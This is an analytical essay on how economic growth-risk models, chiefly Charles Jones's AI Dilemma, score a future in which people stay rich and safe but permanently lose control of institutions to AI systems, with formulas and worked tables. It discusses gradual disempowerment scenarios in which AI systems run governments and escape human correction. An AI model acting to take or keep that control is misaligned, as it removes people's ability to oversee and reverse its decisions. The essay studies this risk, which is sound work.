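# How economic models of AI growth and extinction risk score a future of comfortable human disempowerment

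## The scenario to be scored and the models that score it

Growth-risk models are economic models that weigh extra consumption from artificial intelligence (AI) against a probability of human extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built two of them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask when a society should continue with AI and when it should stop. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. In growth-risk models, the answer depends on how much people consume and whether they live.

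People who study the dangers of AI have described a future in which people live long lives in material comfort but can no longer change the institutions that govern them. Growth-risk models have variables for consumption and survival but none for power. Their equations still produce a score for this future, possibly a very good one. Yet several of the writers who described this future class it as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's potential. To judge whether the score is a mistake, we first need to state both the future and the models precisely.

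### Rich, safe and powerless

Comfortable disempowerment here means a future in which people survive and have plenty, but have permanently lost the power to direct or correct their institutions. Four conditions define it:

1. Humanity survives.
2. Consumption per person keeps rising. Consumption covers everything people use in a year, from food and housing to medicine and entertainment.
3. People die at the rate they would have died at without AI, or at a lower one.
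4. Humanity has permanently lost the power to change its institutions. Elections, strikes and lawsuits may all continue, but they no longer alter what governments and companies do, and no realistic way of getting the power back remains.

The condition on power applies to humanity as a whole. If a few dozen owners of AI companies still decide where society goes, the result is oligarchy, which is a different problem.

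The scenario draws most directly on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. Firms would hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals, governments would do the same, and people would gradually lose influence through a long series of sensible choices.

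Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth in absolute terms but lose their influence. Much of this future is pleasant. Human labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people live off capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income, and the economy booms. A growing share of economic activity has nothing to do with human wants, such as AI systems building computing infrastructure for their own operations. Crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve. Politicians still win elections, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Automated security systems can stop a protest before it forms.

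They call the grim version absolute disempowerment. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. This future violates the condition on consumption, and probably the one on mortality, so a growth-risk model gives it a low score without modification. They also describe a political variant, in which the state turns hostile to human input and citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy. That variant is harder to classify, because a state can oppress well-fed people and the four conditions, strictly read, allow it. The milder case is still the better test, because whatever the models miss there, they also miss under oppression, on a larger scale.

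Kulveit and colleagues object to some parts of the comfortable version more strongly than others. In discussing the economy, they write that even if quality of life never falls below today's level, humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential because it could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. In discussing culture, they say that relative disempowerment is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would have no means of keeping harmful trends in check. These objections are separate, because someone can think that losing power is a harm even if nothing else ever goes wrong, or that it matters only because powerless people cannot repair what goes wrong later. An economist would have to model the two views differently.

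They also warn that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. They treat comfortable disempowerment as a possible stage in that decline, whereas the scenario scored here treats it as a lasting state. Their argument has had some scrutiny, as the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a version of it as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups the argument with several other accounts of slow-moving AI catastrophe and critiques the mechanisms behind them.

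The requirement of permanence comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which distinguishes three endpoints that public debate tends to conflate. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, although people may still be alive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly state that such disempowerment can coexist with survival and material prosperity. The endpoints can overlap, and disempowerment can occur without a prior disaster.

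They set a high bar for calling people disempowered. In their sense, people have meaningful agency if they can, through suitable institutions, shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. This does not require supervising every action of a machine or understanding every component of a power grid. A city that hands its traffic system to software but can take it back has only delegated control. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control counts as disempowerment. In discussing collapse, they add that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The same caution applies to lost power, so a claim that people have lost it permanently needs separate evidence about why they could never regain it.

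*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work from 2024 in which Bales distinguished three situations. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. In these terms, comfortable disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, at least for material goods.

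The likelihood of any of this remains an open question, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate it. Scoring a future does not require an estimate, because the score measures how good that future would be if it came about, and the probability enters the calculation separately.

### Well-being in a single year

A growth-risk model centres on a planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the option with the highest expected total well-being. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a future worth nothing have an expected value of 90. Jones's planner is utilitarian, so it adds up the well-being of everyone alive and weights each person equally.

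Flow utility, u(c), is the well-being a person gets in one year from consumption c. Jones uses a formula that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

The symbol γ stands for curvature, which is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the next dollar adds half as much well-being as before if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3. *The Value of Life and Health Spending*, an earlier paper that Jones co-wrote, explains that the value of extra consumption falls quickly, while each added year of life brings new utility like the year before it. Much of what growth-risk models contribute on AI follows from this difference.

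The other symbol, the constant ū, is the part of flow utility that does not depend on consumption. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, which he can do because the utility scale has no natural starting point. Being alive must then have a utility above zero for people to prefer it. But when γ is above 1, the consumption term is negative at every level of consumption (for γ = 2 it is −1/c), so without ū even a billionaire's life would have lower utility than death. As consumption grows, the negative term shrinks towards zero and flow utility rises towards ū without passing it. So when γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on the well-being a person can get in a year, however rich they become.

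Extinction also scores zero, because everyone is dead. Jones acknowledges that, for his planner, a 10% chance of human extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

### What a year of life is worth

ū can't be observed, so Jones infers it from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose that 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety measure that will save one of them. Together they have paid $10 million for one life, an amount that economists call the value of a statistical life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) expresses the same valuation as one person's willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying. In the 2023 paper, he uses roughly $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. That is about six times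 annual US consumption per person, which was around $40,000.

The dollar figure has since risen. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table the department keeps up to date, recommends $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. That is $355,000 a year over 40 years. Dividing this by the old $40,000 would be wrong because consumption per person has also grown in current dollars, so the higher figure does not by itself make Jones's ratio of 6 obsolete.

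In symbols, the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The numerator is the well-being from one year of life. Dividing it by u′(c), the well-being from one more dollar of consumption, converts it into dollars, and dividing again by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. Jones measures consumption so that today's US average equals 1. u′(c) also equals 1 there, so a value of life of 6 means a flow utility of 6, whatever the curvature γ. With γ = 2, the formula gives ū − 1 = 6, so the constant ū is 7. It is 6.5 with γ = 3 and 6 with γ = 1. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a guide to Jones's paper for non-economists, reports the same ceilings of 7 and 6.5.

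With ū fixed, anyone can work out the flow utility of a very rich person. The values below come straight from the formula:

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 7.00 | 6.50 |

When γ = 2, the first doubling of consumption adds half of all the well-being that higher consumption could add. Well-being has no upper limit when γ = 1, and each doubling adds 0.69.

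The figure of 6 comes from the safety spending of people who can still, to some degree, change the institutions they live under. If having that power makes a year of life more attractive to them, its value is already included in the 6 and therefore in ū. The formula then applies the same ū to people who have lost that power. Nobody can tell from data on risk and spending how much of the 6 that value accounts for, and it might be close to nothing.

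### From one year to a score

A planner also has to add up well-being across years. Discounting gives well-being less weight the later it comes. A year t years ahead has weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Houlden puts the rates for the United States and Britain at roughly 2% to 4%, and expects longtermists, who give great importance to the far future, to choose less than 1%.

The richer of Jones's two models includes births and deaths, so its effective discount rate is ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the mortality rate. Births lower the rate by adding people whose well-being counts, and deaths raise it by removing them. Jones assumes that ρ − b is 1% and that mortality without AI is 1% a year, which he equates with a life expectancy of 100 years. The effective rate is then 2%, so a year of well-being 35 years from now counts about half as much as one today. Cutting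 mortality lowers the rate and gives every later year more weight.

A future's score is the discounted sum of the flow utility of everyone alive in each year. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, each person now alive would contribute 6 / 0.02, or 300 units. Unlimited consumption starting tomorrow would raise that total to 350 if γ = 2, and immediate extinction would reduce it to 0. The units are meaningful only for comparing futures. The planner multiplies the total for the future with AI by the probability that humanity survives the technology's introduction, then compares the result with the total for the future without AI, in which consumption still grows (Jones assumes 2% a year).

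In his introduction, Jones mentions a risk that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but his equations include only annihilation. With some probability every human dies, and otherwise humanity survives and enjoys the gains from AI, an outcome that may be called the success branch. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into a part that runs through a civilization-scale catastrophe and a part that does not. They warn against omitting the second part unless one openly assumes that its probability is zero, and their example of what would be left out is gradual disempowerment. A model with only two outcomes instead counts disempowered people among the survivors, because they are still alive.

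### A price for things that are not consumption

Comparing a loss of power with a gain in income requires a common unit. Economists often use the consumption equivalent, which is the share of today's consumption a person would give up to avoid a loss of well-being. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) shows how much such a conversion can change a comparison. Consumption per person in France in 2005 was 60% of the US level. But the French lived to about 80, against 77 for Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person against 877, and had a more equal distribution of consumption. Jones and Klenow estimated that a random life in France was as good as one with American lifespans, leisure and inequality but 92% of American consumption. Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each added roughly ten percentage points to the French figure.

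They say at the outset that they leave out the direct benefits of political freedom, public safety and the natural environment. It would be easy to add a term for these to their utility function, since leisure is already simply added to the value of consumption, but hard to know what number to give it.

Suppose, for illustration, that losing all influence over institutions cost each person 0.1 units of flow utility a year, and that γ = 2. Someone at today's level of consumption would give up about 9% of it to avoid the loss. Someone ten times as rich would give up half, because extra consumption adds so little utility at that level that falling from ten times today's consumption to five times also lowers utility by just 0.1 units. The loss of well-being is the same in both cases, so a consumption equivalent has to be stated relative to a particular level of consumption, and relative to today's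 level it is about 9% for both people.

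## Writing the scenario in the models' variables

To score comfortable disempowerment, an analyst has to turn a description in words into values for a model's variables. The growth-risk models in this literature mostly use some version of one formula:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · S_t · N_t · u(c_t) dt

W is the score, S_t is the probability that humanity is still alive at time t, and N_t is the number of people at that time. The other terms are the discount weight and flow utility, as before. The integral sums over all years.

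In Jones's richer model, the risk of extinction comes once, when society adopts AI. Everyone dies with probability δ, so S_t drops to 1 − δ and stays there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress makes humanity less likely to survive. They use a hazard rate, which is the probability per year that a disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet, and leave population out. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also use a hazard rate, and their most general formula allows for population size and inequality. In the original papers, δ stands for a one-time extinction probability in Jones's richer model, a hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and the rate at which machines wear out in Growiec and Prettner.

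### What has a variable and what has none

| Feature of the scenario | Variable | Value in comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | S_t | 1 in every year |
| Consumption per person keeps rising | c_t | A rising path |
| People die at the old rate or a lower one | Mortality rate m, which acts through N_t | 1% a year or less, on Jones's figures |
| Number of people | N_t | Left open |
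| How evenly people share consumption | Each person's consumption, in Growiec and Prettner's general formula | Left open |
| How much society gives up for safety | x_t, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Left open |
| AI systems use resources for their own operations | None in W, which counts only what people consume | – |
| Who makes the laws | None | – |
| Whether people can reverse decisions | None | – |
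| Whether people can replace those in charge | None | – |

Mortality affects Jones's score only through the number of people alive. Resources that AI systems use for themselves don't appear in the score, so AI systems could use half the economy without lowering it, as long as the amount that reaches people is the same at each point in time.

The variable closest to a political decision is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's x_t, the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes. Society gives up the rest to lower the risk of disaster, for instance by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. The model has no variable for who chooses x_t, so the score would be the same if an AI system chose the same x_t every year as a parliament would have chosen.

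Jones's models contain even less politics. The planner decides once, at the start, whether to adopt AI or, in the simpler model, how long to run it. Fixed rates and levels determine everything after that, so the models include no later decision that people could lose the power to make.

### Same paths, same score

Suppose that welfare is some function F of the paths of consumption, population and survival, and of nothing else. Let A and B be two futures in which all three paths are the same. Then

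W(A) = F(c, N, S) = W(B)

whoever steers A and whoever steers B.

This argument doesn't depend on the formula at the top of the section, because F can be any function. Changing the curvature, the discount rate or the aversion to extinction changes both scores by the same amount. Growiec and Prettner's general formula can add up everyone's well-being, take the average or count only the worst-off person. If A and B also match person by person, they get the same score under all three rules. To score them differently, an analyst has to give F another fact about the future.

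The models can be tested by comparing two worlds. In the first, voters choose the government and vote it out when they dislike the results. In the second, AI systems run the ministries, courts and central banks, and elections change nothing. In both worlds, humanity survives, population follows the same path, and consumption jumps to ten times today's level and stays there. The scenario has consumption rising further, but holding it constant simplifies the arithmetic. With γ = 2, flow utility is 6.9 a year. At Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, each person now alive contributes 6.9 / 0.02, or 345 units of utility, in both worlds.

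A small difference in consumption would break this tie. If the AI-run institutions raised consumption by 1%, flow utility would rise by about 0.001 units a year, and the planner would prefer them. The loss of control could not offset even this gain, because the models give it no weight. The models aren't biased towards AI rule, though, since the planner would prefer the elected government if it raised consumption by the same 1%.

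Suppose two countries hand their tax and pension systems to the same AI system. In one, parliament can take the task back with a simple vote but never does, because the system works well. In the other, no vote or protest could ever take it back. Taxes, pensions and all their effects are identical in both countries forever, and so are the scores. Yet if the arrangement covered every important institution, it would be delegation in the first country and disempowerment in the second, by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition.

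The second pair would be harder to separate than the first, even with an extra variable. For the first pair, a modeller could record who made the laws in each year, including 2060. The second pair contrasts a power that nobody uses with no power at all. These differ in what people could have done, but a path contains only what they did.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a quantity, H_agency, that could partly fill the gap. It runs from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong and effective human influence, and sits beside biological survival and civilizational capacity in their three-part description of the state of the world. If an economist wrote flow utility as u(c, H), with H for agency, the elected government and the AI-run institutions would no longer get the same score. But Sienicki and Sienicki offer H_agency as shorthand, without a calibrated scale, and they leave open how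 to count influence that some people have and others lack. They also point out that a description of the present state cannot establish whether a loss is permanent. Two societies might have equally little influence today, while only one has a realistic way to regain it, so a model would also need to represent the chances of recovery.

One objection to both pairs is that the paths would soon diverge. A parliament that can cancel a failing pension system will probably cancel it, while a powerless population has to keep it. This seems right, and it gives control an indirect value in growth-risk models, through its effect on consumption and survival. The analyst then has to estimate that effect and include it in the paths. But the objection doesn't apply if the AI system never fails. Kulveit and colleagues worry that mistakes would go uncorrected, which can affect the score. They also worry that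 people would no longer choose their own ends, which can affect the score only if it also changes what people consume or how long they live.

### Three ways to enter the scenario

Suppose that an analyst distinguishes three outcomes of developing AI. People may keep control, they may end up in comfortable disempowerment, or they may go extinct. The expected score is

p(control) · V(control) + p(disempowerment) · V(disempowerment) + p(extinction) · 0

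where p is the probability of each outcome and V is its value. A model with only survival and extinction has no separate place for the middle term. The analyst can put comfortable disempowerment in the success branch, where its value follows from its consumption and population. They can put it with extinction, which sets its value to zero. Or they can leave it out, which sets its probability to zero.

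How the analyst treats comfortable disempowerment can determine whether the model favors adopting AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 75% for control, 20% for comfortable disempowerment and 5% for extinction. If the analyst counts disempowerment as success, the chance of an outcome worth nothing is 5%. If the analyst counts it as extinction, that chance is 25%. If the analyst leaves it out and rescales the other two probabilities, the chance is 5/80, or 6.25%. A planner who would accept a risk of up to 10% would adopt AI in the first and third cases but not in the second.

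The case for putting the scenario in the success branch is that the models define zero as the utility of being dead, and disempowered people are alive. They would presumably still pay to stay alive. People who live under governments they can't remove still avoid danger, so they evidently value their lives. Using the success branch also means the analyst doesn't have to invent a number for the loss of power. The weakness is that ū, as noted earlier, may include some of the value people place on having power.

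Some thinking outside economics supports grouping this scenario with extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki recount, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers who shaped the study of existential risk, both count the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. For someone who cares mainly about what humanity could become, a future that nobody can steer may lose most of its value even if everyone in it lives well.

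But zero is an extreme value. At ten times today's consumption and γ = 2, it implies that powerlessness lowers each person's utility by 6.9 units a year, which is more than the 6 units an average American gets from a year of life today. The planner would be indifferent between this future and everyone dying tomorrow. One can call this future an existential catastrophe and still think that zero is far too low. Sienicki and Sienicki treat existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes rather than a single scale of damage, and they add that including disempowerment requires a normative judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

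A paper that is only about extinction can reasonably leave the scenario out. No one has a reliable estimate of how likely comfortable disempowerment is or how bad it would be, and leaving it out avoids making up figures for either. The result then holds only if comfortable disempowerment doesn't happen, and the author should say so and rescale the other probabilities. An author who instead keeps extinction at 5% and assigns the other 95% to success has counted comfortable disempowerment as success without mentioning it.

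### Telling which one a paper has used

A model's equations are a better guide to how it scores comfortable disempowerment than the phrase "existential risk", which economists define in different ways. The equations show which outcome scores zero and which event produces it. In Jones's model, that event is the death of every human, so comfortable disempowerment falls in the success branch. It is unclear whether he intended this. His conclusion gives examples of what the analysis omits, including spending on AI safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, but loss of control is not among them.

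Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential risk as the risk of extinction "or of an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". In their model, a person's welfare depends on consumption, so disempowerment alone does not count. Readers who know Bostrom and Ord, whom they cite among others for the term, might expect it to. In slides for a January 2025 conference talk, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe the non-lethal version as a catastrophe that permanently sets global welfare to about zero. Extreme poverty under AI rule might qualify, but people with ten times today's consumption would have welfare far above zero, so they too belong in the success branch.

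The 2024 paper also describes the probability of never suffering a catastrophe as the probability that civilization avoids one and, "at least in expectation", enjoys a long and flourishing future. But the equation includes only the avoidance of catastrophe, so any future without one counts toward this probability, including a future in which people have plenty to consume and no say in anything.

The source of the risk estimate also needs checking. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment" at 25%, and an analyst enters this figure as δ in Jones's model. The equations treat the whole 25% as death, so the analyst has given comfortable disempowerment a value of zero. The reverse mismatch can happen if the analyst uses a forecast of extinction alone in a paper whose wording covers more. The results follow from the equations even where the wording differs.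 Growiec and Prettner, for example, define doom more widely than the event they model, so a reader who prefers the wider definition has to work out new results.

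## Scoring it in Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

Jones's paper contains two models, and comfortable disempowerment falls in the success branch of both. In the simpler model, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the richer model, it chooses once whether to adopt AI.

### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simpler model, consumption grows at rate g for as long as society runs the AI, and δ is the hazard rate of extinction during that time. After T years, people consume c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, the expected score is

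e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of AI brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ · u(c) per person for each year of the future. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c). The planner keeps the AI running until the cost equals the gain. Dividing both by δ · c · u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life. N and ρ cancel because they multiply the cost and the gain equally. A planner therefore stops at the same point however much they care about the distant future.

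Jones sets g at 10% and first tries a δ of 1%, so g/δ is 10. Today, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and the planner runs the AI until that value reaches 10. With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4, and consumption has to grow about 55-fold. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Growing 55-fold takes 40 years with the AI running, and the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that time.

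With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's level. The planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 27% gain in consumption and a 2% risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that at today's consumption, so the planner never turns the AI on at any of these three values of γ.

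Because of this jump from 40 years to none, the recommendation can depend heavily on how an analyst classifies comfortable disempowerment. Suppose two analysts with log utility agree on every fact about the technology, including that running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a separate 1% yearly risk of comfortable disempowerment. One counts disempowerment as success, so she enters a δ of 1% and recommends running the AI for 40 years. By then, if humanity has survived, the chance that people have lost control is about one in three. The other counts disempowerment as extinction, so he enters a δ of 2% and recommends never starting.

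The simpler model also assumes that someone can turn the AI off on schedule. With γ = 2 and a δ of 1%, the expected score peaks at 4.5 years of AI use, and after about ten years it falls below the score for never using AI. With log utility, that takes about 95 years. A society that planned a short run but could not end it might therefore have done better not to start. The model has no variable for power, but losing control still lowers the expected score if it exposes people to more years of risk. It makes no difference to the score if the AI systems stop on the planner's date by themselves.

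### Whether to adopt it at all

In the richer model, consumption per person grows at a constant rate g forever and population grows at the birth rate minus the mortality rate, b − m. Jones adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive and gets, for γ above 1,

U(g, m) = N₀ū / (ρ − b + m) + [N₀c₀^(1−γ) / (1−γ)] · 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ−1)g)

N₀ and c₀ are initial population and consumption. The first term is the score if everyone lived at the ceiling ū forever. The second is negative when γ is above 1, and it measures how much of that score is lost because consumption is finite. Faster growth shrinks this loss but doesn't affect the first term.

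With γ = 2 and Jones's other values (an effective discount rate of 2% and a ceiling of 7), the formula per person now alive becomes

U = 350 − 1 / (0.02 + g)

Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and the score is 350 − 25, or 325. That is 93% of the highest score that consumption can produce, so even infinite growth could add only 25 units.

In this model, δ is the one-time probability that adopting AI kills everyone. The risk cutoff is the highest δ at which the planner would still adopt AI, where (1 − δ) times the score with AI just equals the score without it:

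δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

At 10% growth, the score with AI is 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones calculates this cutoff for three curvatures, two growth rates and two mortality rates. The singularity in the table is an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
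|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, the singularity raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Jones derives a formula that explains why:

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v(c₀)) × 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀ / (ρ − b + m))

Here g₀ is growth without AI. The first factor is 1/7, because people today have 6 of a possible 7 units of well-being a year. The second is 1/2, because ordinary growth would deliver half of the missing well-being anyway, once later years are discounted. Their product is 1/14, or 7.1%. If utility is logarithmic, it has no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses curvatures above 1.

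Summaries of these results tend to overstate them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) says that explosive growth outweighs extinction risk in Jones's model only with nearly logarithmic utility or large gains in life expectancy. But with γ = 2 and unchanged mortality, a planner would still adopt AI at a 3% extinction risk. Jones's own figures also vary. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, puts the cutoff for extinction risk at 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, whereas the working paper puts it at 4.9% for γ = 2.

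### A powerless world that grows at 10%

Jones's formula can compare futures that differ in who controls them, though Jones does not make this comparison. In the three futures considered here, AI kills nobody and mortality stays at 1% a year. In the first, society never adopts AI and consumption grows at 2% a year. In the second, people stay in charge of AI and take time to understand and approve what the systems propose, which limits consumption growth to 5%. In the third, AI systems run every important institution, people can never take back control, and consumption grows at 10%.

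The scores below come from putting these growth rates into Jones's formula. With log utility, flow utility starts at 6 and rises by g each year, so the sum simplifies to 6/0.02 + g/0.02². The last row gives the extra probability of extinction that the planner would accept to get the world where people are powerless instead of the one they steer.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 350.0 | 325.0 | 316.7 |
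| People steer AI, 5% growth | 425.0 | 335.7 | 320.8 |
| Comfortable disempowerment, 10% growth | 550.0 | 341.7 | 322.7 |
| Extra extinction risk accepted | 22.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The planner ranks comfortable disempowerment first at every curvature. With γ = 2, disempowerment scores 6 units higher than the future that people steer, a lead equal to 1.7% of its score. The planner would therefore accept a 1.7% risk of extinction to have consumption grow at 10% instead of 5%, without any compensation for the lost power. This is a large risk, which Jones's planner treats as equivalent to the certain death of 1.7% of the population, or about 6 million people in a country of 340 million.

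The result depends on how much growth people give up by staying in charge, and the 5% is only an assumption about that. If people could keep control and still achieve 9% growth, the planner would accept only 0.2% of extra risk to reach 10%. If keeping control meant no faster growth than without AI, the figure would be 4.9%, the same as Jones's cutoff for adopting AI. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that staying in charge would reduce growth, but they do not estimate by how much. In their account, firms and governments hand over decisions to keep up with rivals who have already done so.

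Most of the powerless world's advantage comes early. With γ = 2, its residents are better off by e^(−0.05t) − e^(−0.1t) units in year t. This difference peaks at 0.25 units in year 14, when consumption is four times today's level in the powerless world and twice today's level in the other. It falls to 0.08 by year 50 and below 0.01 by year 100, because both populations are by then rich enough to be close to the ceiling. Faster growth therefore hardly matters after a century, but the loss of power is permanent. With log utility there is no ceiling, so the difference increases by 0.05 units every year forever. Discounting keeps the total finite, but the total is still large enough to justify a 23% risk.

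The planner's preference for comfortable disempowerment also depends on people's starting income, and is strongest on behalf of those who are poor now. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk to get it. With γ = 2 and the same ceiling, someone who consumes half the US average today would accept 3.6% of extra risk to live in the powerless world instead of the one that people steer. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept 0.9%.

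The choice may also fall to people who are unusually willing to take risks. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If an AI company's founders had log utility and everyone else had a γ of 2, the founders would accept 13 times as much extinction risk as everyone else would to reach the powerless world.

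### What longer lives add

In the table of cutoffs, halving mortality matters far more to the planner than infinite wealth when γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. With nearly logarithmic utility, infinite wealth matters more. Jones explains that reductions in mortality are in the same units as extinction risk, whereas extra consumption adds little as utility nears its ceiling. Notes on his lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, describe accepting extinction risk in return for lower mortality as trading lives against lives instead of lives against consumption.

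Suppose the powerless world halves mortality to 0.5% a year, which in Jones's terms doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, its score rises from 341.7 to 458. A future in which people keep control and mortality remains at 1% scores 335.7, so the planner would accept an extra extinction risk of 27% to get the powerless world instead. Even without any extra growth, at 2% a year, the powerless world with halved mortality scores 438, compared with 350 for a future in which people keep control and consumption becomes infinite but mortality stays at 1%.

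A much smaller medical advantage could also decide the comparison. If both futures grew at 5%, AI rule would only need to raise life expectancy from 100 years to about 103.5 to give the powerless world a score of 341.7. In this model, those 3.5 extra years are worth as much as doubling the growth rate from 5% to 10%.

But if people can halve mortality while staying in charge, their future scores 451.3 and the powerless one scores 458. The gap widens from 6 units to 6.7 because everyone has longer to enjoy the difference in consumption. It shrinks as a share of the score, though, so the extra risk that the planner would accept falls from 1.7% to 1.5%. Longer lives therefore strongly favour comfortable disempowerment only if people must lose power to get them, and it is not obvious why they would have to. A society could use AI to discover drugs and still keep control of its courts, budgets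 and elections, although it might approve treatments more slowly.

Part of the gain from lower mortality comes from a larger population. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a century there are about 65% more people than there would otherwise be, and the planner counts all their well-being. To show that the result doesn't depend on permanent population growth, Jones offers a second calculation. In it, the same number of people are born each year, they live a fixed number of years, and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles both the population and total well-being, so the planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction for the longer lives.

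Giving the future more weight makes the planner accept less extinction risk for higher consumption but more for longer lives. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%. With γ = 2 and unchanged mortality, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With halved mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the effective discount rate falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05%, and the score is almost inversely proportional to that rate.

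The choice between the two futures with AI follows the same pattern. At the lower discount rate, the planner accepts only 0.7% extra extinction risk for the powerless world if mortality is 1% in both futures, but 91% if mortality is halved only in the powerless world. Concern for the distant future can therefore count very strongly in favor of disempowerment in Jones's model, although some people with that concern oppose disempowerment because it would last so long.

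### How far the numbers can be trusted

Jones describes his two values for the yearly extinction risk as "completely made up". He chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The richer model instead solves for the highest acceptable extinction risk, but using that cutoff still requires an estimate of the actual risk. Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

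Jones's later work makes immediate 10% growth look less plausible. Most production requires many tasks, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slowest tasks weak links and expects them to delay the large gains until AI can do nearly all of them. In slides for a talk with the same title, he simulates two cases. The growth rates marked on his chart range from 2.3% to 3.0% if AI continues past patterns of automation, and from 4.7% to 13.0% if progress as rapid as that in computer chips spreads to everything.

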